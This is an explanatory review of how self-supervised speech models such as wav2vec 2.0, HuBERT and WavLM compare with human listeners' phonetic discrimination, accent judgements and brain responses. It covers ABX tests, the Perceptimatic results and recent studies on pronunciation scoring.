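# Are self-supervised speech representations human-like? Comparisons with human perception and brain responses

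## What is being compared when a speech model is called human-like?

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from recordings of speech without transcripts. Training removes parts of each recording and gradually adjusts the network's weights until it can identify what belongs there. This is called "self-supervised" because the right answers come from the recording itself. Infants also learn the sounds of their language by hearing it, long before anyone teaches them letters, so researchers have asked whether the models come to process speech in a way similar to humans. They compare the models with listeners' judgements about which speech sounds are alike and with brain activity recorded while people listen.

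"Human-like" can mean several things in these comparisons, and a model may match people in one respect and miss badly in another.

### Speech sounds and the listener's language

Speech reaches the ear as a continuous change in air pressure, with no gaps between the sounds, and the same word makes a different waveform each time, depending on the speaker, the neighbouring words and the room. Phoneticians nevertheless divide speech into phones, the individual sounds as someone produces them. A phoneme is a category of phones that speakers of a language treat as one sound and use to tell words apart. English speakers say the p of "pin" with a puff of air and the p of "spin" without one. These are two phones but one phoneme, because no two English words differ only in the puff. Replacing the first sound of "right" with an l gives a different word, "light", so English /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes.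 (Slashes mark phonemes and square brackets mark phones.) A contrast is a pair of phones that a listener or a model has to tell apart.

Japanese has one phoneme in the region where English has /r/ and /l/, and adults who grew up with Japanese often confuse "right" and "light". The acoustic difference is large and lies mostly in the third formant, a resonance of the vocal tract that shows up as a band of energy in the sound. In *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination*, Akimoto, Takahasi and colleagues (2026) measured the third formant in ten native English speakers and found that, fifty milliseconds into the syllable, it averaged 1,944 Hz for "ra" and 2,999 Hz for "la". Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) write in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* that English listeners are more sensitive to the third formant than to the second when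 they tell these sounds apart, whereas Japanese listeners are about equally sensitive to both.

This divergence starts in infancy. Between 6–8 and 10–12 months, American infants get much better at telling "la" from "ra", while the contrast stays hard for Japanese infants. Infants generally get worse at distinguishing foreign vowels by 6 to 8 months and foreign consonants by 10 to 12 months. Training can reverse some of this loss in adults. *Successful non-native speech perception is linked to frequency following response phase consistency* cites studies in which Japanese speakers reached near-native accuracy on /l/ and /r/ after training, though some learners still struggle after extensive practice. English speakers also have trouble with some foreign contrasts, such as the vowels of French "rue" (street) and "roue" (wheel). A claim that a model resembles human listeners therefore has to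 specify which listeners.

Engineers have long summarised speech with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, they take a window of about 25 milliseconds, measure the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match human pitch perception, take logarithms, and compress the result into a short list of numbers, often 13. They repeat this every 10 milliseconds. MFCCs are a useful baseline because they involve no training. If a trained network matches listeners no better than MFCCs do, its training has not improved the match.

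### How the models learn

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) describes a model, CPC, that learns by predicting upcoming speech. A convolutional encoder, a stack of learned filters that slide along the signal, turns the raw waveform into one vector (a list of numbers) for every 10 milliseconds. A recurrent network processes these vectors in order and keeps a running summary, from which the model predicts the next 12 vectors, or 120 milliseconds of speech. Training only rewards a prediction for being closer to the true future vector than to vectors taken from elsewhere, so the model does not have to reproduce the sound itself.

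How far ahead the network predicts matters a good deal. Neighbouring 10-millisecond slices are nearly alike, so a network can predict the next one without learning anything about speech. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to name the current phone from the network's output. When the network predicted only 2 steps ahead, the classifier was right 28.5% of the time, hardly better than the 27.6% it reached when the network had random weights. With 12 steps, it reached 64.6%.

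Later work on listeners mostly uses a variant from *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (Rivière, Joulin and colleagues, 2020). This variant has a different recurrent layer, uses a small transformer to make the predictions, and removes a normalisation step that leaked information about later sound into earlier time steps. The network remains causal, so its summary at any moment depends only on sound that has already arrived.

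Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, dropped that restriction and hid parts of the middle instead. Their model works as follows.

1. A convolutional encoder turns the waveform into frames, one about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound.
2. A masking step replaces about 49% of the frames with one fixed, learned vector. The hidden stretches average 299 milliseconds. Rivière and colleagues take 80 milliseconds as the average length of a phoneme, so a typical stretch hides three or four of them, too many to fill in by interpolating between the edges.
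3. A transformer, a network in which every frame can draw on every other frame, computes an output for each position from the frames that remain, both before and after it.
4. Separately, a quantiser converts the original frames into entries from a learned dictionary. It picks one of 320 entries from each of two codebooks, which allows 102,400 combinations.
5. For each hidden frame, the model has to pick out the true dictionary entry from a line-up that also contains 100 distractors.

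The contrastive loss measures how badly the model does at step 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $t$ is the position of a hidden frame, $c_t$ is the transformer's output there, and $q_t$ is the quantised version of the true frame. $Q_t$ is the set of 101 candidates, including $q_t$, and $\tilde{q}$ is each candidate in turn. The function sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right candidate. The temperature $\kappa$, set to 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity affect that probability. If $c_t$ is equally similar to all 101 candidates, the probability is 1/101 and the loss is about 4.6. If the similarity is 1 for the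 true frame and 0 for every distractor, the probability is over 99% and the loss is close to zero. With $\kappa$ at 1, those same similarities would give a probability of under 3%. A second term in the full loss pushes the model to use all the dictionary entries about equally often.

The distractors are other hidden frames from the same utterance, so they share the same voice and room. What was being said at that moment therefore helps the model pick the right frame, while the speaker's voice does not. The CPC experiments support this reading. When van den Oord and colleagues took distractors only from other recordings, phone accuracy was 57.3% with a mix of speakers and 64.6% when all the distractors came from the same speaker.

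HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) has nearly the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 but is not trained to pick out the correct target from distractors. Before training, k-means clustering sorts all the frames of the training audio into 100 groups by their MFCCs and the MFCCs' rates of change. The network then receives masked speech and predicts the group number of each hidden frame. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct number. These first labels are crude, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more than good ones. After the first round, they discard the labels, cluster the frames again into 500 groups using a middle layer of the trained network, and train a second time on the new labels. People usually mean this second-round model when they say HuBERT.

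*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same idea. It mixes noise or a second talker into up to half the length of some training recordings, and trains the network to predict the labels of the main speaker's clean original. Its 94,000 hours of training audio were also more varied, and included podcasts, YouTube and recordings from the European Parliament. The standard wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models learned from volunteers reading English audiobooks aloud, which is very different from what a baby hears.

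### What researchers take out of a model

The smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models have a convolutional encoder followed by 12 transformer layers, and each transformer layer outputs 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Those numbers are the layer's representation, or embedding, of that moment. To get one vector for a whole phone, researchers usually run the full recording through the network and average a layer's outputs between the start and end of the phone.

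A study that compares a model such as wav2vec 2.0 with people is comparing one of its layers, often the one that matched best, and the layers differ in what they encode. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) found that the encoding of acoustic, phonetic and word-level properties strengthens and weakens across the layers, in a pattern that varies with the training objective. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies generally find acoustic detail and voice encoded most strongly in the early layers, and the identity of phones and words in the middle or later ones.

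Researchers usually find out what a layer contains with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's output to identify, say, the phone or the speaker. The phone accuracies above came from a probe, and the full results from van den Oord and colleagues show how to interpret such numbers. All four rows use the same test material, with 41 possible phones and 251 possible speakers.

| Input to the linear classifier | Phones correct | Speakers correct |
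|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| MFCCs | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same network, trained on the labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

The CPC representation encodes both the phone and the speaker's identity, mixed together in the same 256 numbers. Adding one hidden layer to the linear probe raised phone accuracy from 64.6% to 72.5%, so some of the phonetic information was in a form that a linear classifier could not extract. Probes can show that information is available in a layer, but not whether the network uses it.

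A model pre-trained on unlabelled audio cannot transcribe speech until engineers fine-tune it, by adding an output layer for letters and continuing training on recordings with transcripts. After pre-training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio, wav2vec 2.0 got only 4.8% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings when fine-tuned on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings). Fine-tuning also changes the existing layers. In the self-supervised wav2vec 2.0, linguistic information peaks in the middle layers and declines as the last layers specialise in the masking task, whereas in the fine-tuned version it persists to the last layer.

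Supervised recognisers learn from transcripts throughout training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained one such system, Whisper, to output the text that accompanied 680,000 hours of internet audio (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Researchers often compare supervised models with self-supervised ones, because if both resemble listeners equally closely, the resemblance does not depend on learning without labels.

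Human brain responses to speech are mostly recorded in three ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, in small volumes called voxels, and takes one to four seconds for each whole-brain image (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*). Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, in patients who are having surgery, and tracks electrical activity within milliseconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the same kind of activity from the scalp, just as fast but with less precision about where it comes from. If fMRI takes an image every two seconds, wav2vec 2.0 produces about a hundred frames between images, and the blood response lags the sound by several seconds, so fMRI can hardly resolve a single phone, while ECoG can.

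### Five things "human-like" can mean

Often the claim is that a model makes the same errors as people. The evidence comes from transcription of distorted speech and from discrimination tests, above all the ABX task, in which a listener decides whether a sound X is more like A or B. An equal average score is weak evidence that the errors are the same. Radford and colleagues point out that recognisers trained on the audiobook collection LibriSpeech match or beat a person on recordings from that collection but make roughly twice as many errors as a person on other datasets. The recognisers are trained on material very similar to the test, whereas people take it without such practice. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. If a model trained on Japanese recordings is human-like, it should have trouble telling English /r/ from /l/ but distinguish the contrasts that Japanese listeners find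 easy.

A finer claim concerns the similarity between sounds. A person may never confuse the vowels in either of two pairs and still hear one pair as much closer together. Every layer of a model also defines distances between sounds, so researchers can check whether the pairs that are close together in the model are the pairs that people find hard to tell apart. This test is demanding because it uses the layer's representations unchanged. If a layer mixes voice with phonetic content, it may place two speakers' versions of the same vowel far apart.

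To test how well a layer predicts brain activity, researchers fit a regression, called an encoding model, from the layer's output to recorded activity and check its predictions on held-out recordings. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain with self-supervised learning* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) did this with fMRI from 412 people who listened to audiobooks. The regression can weight each of the 768 numbers in the layer's output separately and give little or no weight to those unrelated to the brain signal. A layer can therefore predict brain activity well even if its own distances look nothing like a listener's.

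A fourth claim is about the course of learning. Testing it requires training a model from scratch on a plausible amount of speech and examining it along the way. Millet and colleagues used 600 hours per model, which they consider roughly comparable to what infants hear in early language acquisition. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch, saved copies throughout, and tracked nine kinds of linguistic structure, from acoustic detail to syntax. The structures emerged along different trajectories, but the order depended partly on the training task. In second-round HuBERT models, they developed more in parallel than in wav2vec 2.0. This dependence makes it harder to infer the order of infant learning from a model. Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) say in *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants* that algorithms reproduce some aspects of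 infants' early phonetic learning but still fail to reproduce their learning trajectories.

The strongest claim is that a model and a human listener work by the same mechanism. Similar behaviour is not enough to establish this, as Feldman and colleagues illustrate with two accounts of how infants learn speech sounds. In the standard account, infants form phonetic categories in their first year, and these categories then make native contrasts easier to hear and foreign ones harder. In their alternative account, infants first learn a new perceptual space, in which some sounds move farther apart and others closer together, and divide it into categories only later. Both accounts predict that a Japanese infant will struggle to distinguish /r/ from /l/, so observing this difficulty does not show which is right. To investigate the mechanism, researchers vary one factor at a time (the objective,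 the training audio or the architecture) and see when the resemblance disappears.

At a detailed level, wav2vec 2.0 is not human-like. Its transformer processes each moment of speech using sound that comes later, in training excerpts of up to about 15 seconds, whereas people can't wait that long to work out the first word. CPC is closer to a human listener in this respect. The broader question of whether people become attuned to the sounds of their native language by predicting missing sound from its surroundings remains open.

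### Who needs which kind of resemblance

Researchers who study infants care most about learning and mechanism. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, proposed to "reverse engineer" the infant by building a system that learns from sensory input as close as possible to a baby's, then giving the system and people the same tests. If a network with no labels or built-in phone categories acquires a native listener's biases, then neither is necessary for acquiring them, though infants might still rely on something similar.

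Prediction alone is useful to neuroscientists. With an accurate model of brain responses, they can simulate an experiment before scanning anyone and compare theories by how much of the recorded activity each one accounts for. Millet and colleagues also chose wav2vec 2.0 because it can learn from 600 hours of raw sound. Earlier networks that matched the brain had usually learned from text, human-made labels, or far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

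The case is less settled for speech technology. Millet and Dunbar (2022), in *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, argue that native-language biases probably help people follow speech despite noise and changes of speaker, so engineers who want systems as robust as people should check whether their models have these biases. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from infants, who tend to do better at language later if they specialise more strongly in their native sounds. But the models are also used to recognise languages with few transcripts, and there such biases could be a disadvantage. Rivière and colleagues trained their CPC model on English only, froze it, and fitted a phone classifier with one hour of speech in each of ten other languages. The classifier got 44.5% of phones wrong on average, compared with 87.6% for a network trained on that hour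 alone. A model as specialised in English as an adult listener might well have done worse.

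## Do the models find the same speech sounds hard to tell apart as listeners do?

The most direct way to compare a speech model with people is to give both the same listening test and see where each makes mistakes. For speech sounds, that test is usually the ABX task, in which listeners only have to choose which of two sounds is more like a third. The model needs no further training to do the task.

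### One trial, for a listener and for a model

A listener hears three short recordings, A, B and X, and says whether X is more like A or B. A and B differ in exactly one phone, as "pap" and "pip" do, and X is a separate recording of one of those two sequences. The recording that matches X is the target, and the other is the distractor. Listeners who score close to 50% on a contrast, the rate expected from guessing, can hardly hear it. In *Perceptimatic* (Millet and Dunbar, 2020), X comes from a different speaker than A and B, so listeners cannot simply match voices. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "first for sure" to "second for sure", which the analysis mostly reduced to right or wrong.

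A model does not output an answer, so researchers compute one from its representations. They run the three recordings through the network and keep the output of one layer. In wav2vec 2.0, a 240-millisecond syllable becomes about twelve vectors. The researchers then compare vectors by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, so vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

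Two recordings of "pap" rarely have the same length, and one speaker may stretch the vowel where another lingers on the final consonant. Dynamic time warping deals with this by finding the cheapest way to line the two sequences up. Every frame of one recording has to pair with at least one frame of the other, and the pairs have to stay in temporal order. If $d(m,n)$ is the cosine distance between frame $m$ of one recording and frame $n$ of the other, the lowest total cost of an alignment that ends at that pair is

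$$T(m,n) = \min\{T(m-1,n-1),\; T(m-1,n),\; T(m,n-1)\} + d(m,n)$$

The three terms in the minimum correspond to reaching a pair of frames by advancing in both recordings at once, in only the first, or in only the second. The distance between the two sounds is the cost at the last pair of frames divided by the number of frames in the longer recording.

In an invented example, the target has two frames and X has three. The first target frame is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 away from the frames of X, and the second is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 away. The alignment with the smallest total distance pairs the first target frame with the first two frames of X and the second target frame with the last one. The total distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.5, and dividing by three gives 0.50.

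Suppose that the same procedure puts the distractor at 0.62. The delta value is the distance to the wrong answer minus the distance to the right one:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{DTW}(M_{\text{other}}, M_X) - \mathrm{DTW}(M_{\text{target}}, M_X) = 0.62 - 0.50 = 0.12$$

Here $M$ is the layer's representation of a recording, and "other" is the distractor. Delta is positive, so the model counts as correct. If the distractor had been at a distance of 0.45, delta would have been −0.05 and the model would have counted as wrong. The model's ABX score is the share of trials with a positive delta. X is clearly nearer the target when delta is 0.12, but only slightly nearer when it is 0.01. If the layer resembles human hearing, more listeners should answer the 0.12 trial correctly than the 0.01 trial.

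Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, describe ABX as a standard evaluation for self-supervised speech models, partly because it needs no probe and measures only what the distances in a layer already separate. The best models now make few mistakes on it. *GSLM2* (2026) lists error rates for the best layer of each model, averaged over trials with the same speaker and trials with different speakers. The standard wav2vec 2.0 gets 5.8% of trials wrong, HuBERT 4.5% and WavLM 3.9%. The two larger versions of HuBERT do no better, at 4.7% and 4.8%. Spin, which retrains the last two layers to ignore who is speaking, lowers HuBERT's error rate to 3.3%, but Poli and colleagues found that it also makes the model worse at telling speakers apart.

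In Millet and Dunbar's 2020 comparison, a high score did not guarantee a human-like pattern of errors. A conventional recogniser trained on transcripts got 92.8% of French trials and 91.8% of English ones right, near the top in both languages, but its deltas predicted listeners' answers unusually poorly. A much simpler system, which only sorted short slices of sound into clusters, scored 86.5% and 88.7% and predicted listeners' answers better than almost every other system.

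### Two ways to score the agreement

In their larger study of 2022, Millet and Dunbar measured agreement in two ways. The first starts from single responses. A probit regression estimates the probability that a given listener gets a given trial right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta + \ldots)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The dots stand for factors that affect the answer but don't depend on the model: whether the right answer came first, how late in the session the trial fell, who the listener was, and which experiment the trial belonged to. With invented coefficients of $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = 5$, a delta of 0.12 gives $\Phi(1.1)$, or an 86% chance that the listener answers correctly. The trial then contributes the logarithm of 0.86, about −0.15, if the listener was right, or the logarithm of 0.14,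 about −2.0, if the listener was wrong. The sum of these contributions over all responses is the log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the better the deltas predict listeners' responses. It is useful only for comparing models on the same responses.

The second measure compares listeners and model on contrasts, or pairs of phones. For each pair, Millet and Dunbar averaged the listeners' accuracy over all the trials that test it and did the same for the model's deltas. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages. It is 1 if the contrasts run from hardest to easiest in the same order for listeners and model, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

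These measures can disagree because a trial can be hard for two reasons. The two phones may be close, or this particular recording may be unclear, perhaps because the speaker swallowed the vowel. Take two contrasts with three trials each (the numbers are invented):

| Trial | Listeners correct | Model's delta |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast P, 1 | 95% | 0.20 |
| Contrast P, 2 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Contrast P, 3 | 65% | 0.04 |
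| **Average of P** | **80%** | **0.12** |
| Contrast Q, 1 | 90% | 0.22 |
| Contrast Q, 2 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Contrast Q, 3 | 60% | 0.06 |
| **Average of Q** | **75%** | **0.14** |

The Spearman correlation over the six trials is 0.83 because the deltas follow the clarity of the recordings. Averaging the trials leaves only the difference between P and Q, and the model's order for these two is the reverse of the listeners'.

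### Good on single recordings, poor on contrasts

Perceptimatic is a collection of ABX experiments and the answers people gave in them. The version that Millet and Dunbar used in 2022 combines five experiments. It has 662 contrasts, 4,231 triplets (sets of A, B and X), and answers from 259 French-speaking and 280 English-speaking participants. The sounds come from French, English, Brazilian Portuguese, Turkish, Estonian and German. Some triplets are three-phone snippets cut from audiobooks, originally for the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a competition for systems that learn from speech without transcripts. Others are nonsense words that speakers read aloud.

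Millet and Dunbar trained CPC, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch on 600 hours of French and, separately, on 600 hours of English. They compared the French-trained models with French listeners and the English-trained models with English listeners. As a supervised reference, they trained DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, to output phonemes from the same recordings. They also trained each self-supervised model on 595 hours of sound without human voices, such as music, animals and street noise, to test how much of any resemblance to listeners comes from training on speech rather than from the architecture and general exposure to sound.

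The table gives the share of trials that each got right when the stimuli were in the listeners' own language.

| | Audiobook snippets, French | Audiobook snippets, English | Vowels, French | Vowels, English | Read nonsense words, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| MFCCs | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| DeepSpeech | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
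| CPC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| HuBERT | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| wav2vec 2.0, non-speech | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| HuBERT, non-speech | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On the audiobook snippets, the speech-trained models beat the listeners, while the non-speech controls do about as well as MFCCs. Training on speech therefore adds about ten percentage points. But on French vowels, wav2vec 2.0 does worse than MFCCs and much worse than French listeners, and its non-speech control performs close to chance.

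The controls, which were trained on street noise and music, also predicted listeners' responses less well than MFCCs on both measures of agreement. MFCCs are computed with a signal-processing formula and involve no learning. Any resemblance between the speech-trained models and listeners therefore comes from training on speech.

How closely the models match listeners depends on the measure. On the log-likelihood of single responses, wav2vec 2.0 did at least as well as the supervised recogniser, DeepSpeech, and slightly better for French listeners, with CPC and HuBERT close behind. On the correlation over contrasts, DeepSpeech came first and all three self-supervised models did worse than MFCCs. To find out whether the statistic or the averaging within contrasts caused the difference, Millet and Dunbar also computed the Spearman correlation over single stimuli. The results resembled those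 for log-likelihood, so the averaging is responsible. The models' distances reflect which recordings are hard to tell apart, but not which pairs of phones people find hard across recordings.

More training data helped only slightly, and ready-made models trained on 960 hours of English or 4,500 hours of French still did worse than MFCCs on contrasts. The choice of labels mattered more. DeepSpeech matched listeners better when trained to output phonemes than when trained to output ordinary spelling. Millet and Dunbar take this as a sign that people use something like phoneme categories in the task, and suggest that self-supervised models might become more human-like if their training pushed them towards longer, phone-sized units.

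On the set of vowel contrasts from many languages, however, the self-supervised models beat MFCCs, though not the supervised recogniser. Some of the smaller experiments in the collection contain few contrasts, so the overall ranking depends more on the larger ones.

### Categories and fine detail

A separate study of that vowel set tested whether listeners rely on categories at all. According to the Perceptual Assimilation Model, a theory from second-language research, people hear foreign sounds through the phonemes of their own language, and two foreign sounds are easy to tell apart if they map to native phonemes differently. English speakers, for example, hear one vowel of a particular Thai pair as the vowel of "cup" and the other as no particular English vowel, so they distinguish the two easily. On the rival view, which resembles Feldman and colleagues' account of infant learning, listeners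 rely on detailed representations of sound tuned by their native language, without categories.

Millet, Chitoran and Dunbar (2021), in *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model*, tested both on 61 vowels from six languages, arranged in 79 contrasts. One group of 81 French and 80 English speakers did an ABX task in which X was spoken in a different voice. Noise was added so that accuracy would not reach 100% on all the easy contrasts. A separate group of 68 French and 70 English speakers heard the vowels one at a time and picked the closest native vowel from a list of example words.

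The second experiment yields a prediction for the first, through the overlap score. Let $v_p[i]$ be the share of listeners who heard vowel $p$ as native vowel $i$. Then

$$\text{overlap}(p_1, p_2) = \sum_i \min(v_{p_1}[i],\, v_{p_2}[i])$$

Suppose 70% of English listeners hear the first foreign vowel as the one in "beat" and 30% as the one in "bit", while 20% hear the second as the one in "beat", 50% as "bit" and 30% as "boot". The smaller shares for "beat", "bit" and "boot" are 20%, 30% and 0%, which add up to an overlap of 0.5. The overlap is 1 if everyone hears both foreign vowels as the same native vowel, and 0 if the two share no answers. The theory predicts that people will confuse two vowels more often when their overlap is higher.

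Millet and colleagues compared this score with deltas from MFCCs, a clustering model, and two versions of wav2vec 2.0. One version was trained on 10,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 23 languages, and the other was the same model after fine-tuning to recognise French or English phonemes. The overlap score predicted listeners best in most comparisons, followed by the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. The purely self-supervised version did not clearly outperform MFCCs or clustering, so the fine-tuned model's good result is partly due to the phoneme labels. The overlap score also predicted where French and English listeners would differ, which the models hardly did.

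Still, the overlap score was not enough. It comes from human judgements of the same vowels, so if sorting sounds into native phonemes were all that people do, it should have predicted their ABX answers almost perfectly, and it did not. Millet and colleagues then put both predictors into one regression:

| Log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) | English listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|
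| Overlap score alone | −7,483.9 | −6,931.7 |
| Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 alone | −7,584.0 | −6,896.0 |
| Both | −7,347.5 | −6,759.1 |

For both groups, the combination predicted answers significantly better than either predictor alone, so each predictor holds information that the other lacks. Two foreign vowels may both sound like the vowel in "beat" to an English speaker and yet be audibly different, a difference that wav2vec 2.0 captures but the overlap score does not reflect. However, wav2vec 2.0 does not capture a listener's tendency to group two clearly different vowels together because English has only one category for both. The gain from combining them is modest. Each group gave more than 12,000 answers, so a log-likelihood improvement of about 140 is roughly 0.01 per answer, or a one percent higher probability for the listener's actual answer.

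### Whole accents instead of single sounds

The models do much better when listeners judge a speaker rather than a sound. In *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech*, Bartelds, de Vries and colleagues (2022) used 280 recordings of non-native speakers, with 99 native languages between them, reading the same 69-word English paragraph. More than a thousand Americans had rated the accents from 1 (very foreign) to 7 (native), averaging 157 ratings per recording. To measure each recording's distance from native English, the researchers used dynamic time warping to align every word with the same word from each of 115 native speakers, then averaged the distances over words and speakers.

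The correlation between this distance and the ratings was −0.85 for wav2vec 2.0 and −0.87 for a version fine-tuned on English transcripts. The correlations are negative because speakers farther from native speech got lower ratings. The correlation was −0.71 for distances computed from MFCCs and −0.77 for distances computed from careful phonetic transcriptions. In a regression, the fine-tuned model's distances explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and adding the MFCC and transcription distances raised that to only 77%.

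The models improve on MFCCs partly because they are less sensitive to differences that listeners ignore. Bartelds and colleagues recorded the word "living" repeatedly on a laptop and on a phone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average MFCC distance between normal pronunciations rose from 0.23 to 0.88 when the recording device changed. For the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, it rose only from 0.18 to 0.29, while lengthening the first syllable raised it to 0.91.

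The match was weaker with other material. For 62 Dutch speakers of English, whose accents differ less, the correlation was −0.71 for the fine-tuned model, about the same as for transcriptions (−0.70). For fifteen Norwegian dialects it was 0.49, against 0.66 for transcriptions. These correlations are positive because the raters scored how different a dialect sounded from their own. Neither the English-trained model nor the multilingual one, which did equally well, had been trained on Norwegian.

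These results are more consistent with the failure on contrasts than they seem. An accent rating sums up dozens of sounds, so a distance measure can be wrong about many phone pairs and still rank the speakers correctly once the errors average out. The speakers also ranged from barely intelligible to almost native, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

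Most recent work continues the research on accents with newer models. In *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring*, McIntosh, Smit and colleagues (2026) used the last layer of the large WavLM model to measure how far recordings of Japanese students reading English and foreign students reading Japanese were from native recordings. They compared these distances with expert raters' scores, using the experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark.

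| What the experts scored | WavLM with each expert | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences, phones | 0.576 | 0.536 |
| English single words, phones | 0.614 | 0.721 |
| Japanese sentences, overall | 0.645 | 0.604 |
| Japanese words, one difficult sound | 0.319 | 0.478 |

On sentences, the model agrees with the average expert slightly better than the experts agree among themselves, but this doesn't show that it judges speech as well as a human. Each expert's score contains some personal noise. The noise of both experts lowers the correlation between them, whereas the correlation between an expert and a fixed formula is lowered only by that one expert's noise. If the experts share one underlying judgement and differ only by independent noise, a perfect predictor of that judgement would correlate with each of them at the square root of their mutual correlation. For English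 sentences that is √0.536, or about 0.73, well above the model's 0.576.

The bottom row is the most relevant to speech sounds, and it shows the widest gap between the model and the experts. In that task, the experts listened for one feature of a word, such as a long vowel, and ignored the rest, while the model's distance covered the whole word.

*A Native-Reference Coordinate Geometry for L2 Pronunciation Deviation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Raissi, Phan and Kurimo, 2026) removed the need for learners and native speakers to read the same text. It averaged a layer's vectors for each phone in its phonetic context across native speech, then measured how far a learner's averages from spontaneous speech were from the native ones. This distance correlated at about −0.5 with the learner's overall speaking level. The large wav2vec 2.0 did worse than WavLM in every comparison of full results.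 Speaking level is a rough stand-in for pronunciation, since it also covers grammar and vocabulary, and systems trained directly on the level scores reach about 0.83.

A third group of studies predicts how well listeners understand a speaker. Chernyak, Bradlow and colleagues (2024), in *A perceptual similarity space for speech based on self-supervised speech representations*, found that native listeners transcribed a non-native speaker less accurately the farther the speaker's sentences were, in that space, from native recordings of the same sentences. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, in *Predicting relative intelligibility from inter-talker distances in a perceptual similarity space*, extended the approach because accounts based on separate acoustic cues had not fully explained why some talkers are easier to understand than others.

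*Latent speech representations learned through self-supervised learning predict listeners' generalization*, by Jin, Zhu and Jaeger, uses data from an earlier experiment in which 320 people transcribed 80 sentences from one set of talkers and then 16 sentences from a Mandarin-accented talker. Jin and colleagues used a HuBERT model, fine-tuned for word recognition, to measure how similar each test word was to the way the earlier talkers said that word. People transcribed the more similar words correctly more often, even after accounting for the kind of talkers they had heard first. The kind of talkers also helped predict accuracy beyond this similarity, so similarity in HuBERT explains only part of the benefit of the earlier exposure.

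The same paper gives reason for caution about asking people to judge similarity directly, because in the original experiment listeners' ratings of how alike two talkers sounded only weakly predicted whether practice with one helped with the other. The ratings may reflect pitch, speed and creakiness of voice, which have little to do with how an accent changes the phones. A model may therefore represent the speech sounds accurately even if its similarity scores don't match listeners' ratings.

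These studies add evidence that distances in the models track accent and intelligibility. None of them repeats the Perceptimatic test of phone contrasts with WavLM or later models, so they do not overturn the 2022 finding that the models rank phone contrasts by difficulty less like listeners than MFCCs do.

### Inattentive listeners and well-chosen layers

One objection to the ABX comparison is that the human scores are too low. On the read nonsense words, listeners got 74% and MFCCs got 88%, and it is hard to believe that native English speakers hear English worse than MFCCs, which summarize the spectrum in thirteen numbers. Participants did the task online, many of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. For the 2020 data, Millet and Dunbar kept 184 people and rejected 115 others for not finishing or for failing at least three of twelve very easy trials,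 such as telling "cat" from "dog", but people who pass such checks can still lose focus.

Lapses of attention alone could explain wav2vec 2.0's lead over listeners on the audiobook snippets. A listener who would get 92% right with full attention, but guesses on one trial in six, scores 85%. Lapses and the need to remember A while B plays can lower listeners' scores but not the model's. So the models' higher ABX scores are not evidence that they tell speech sounds apart better than people do.

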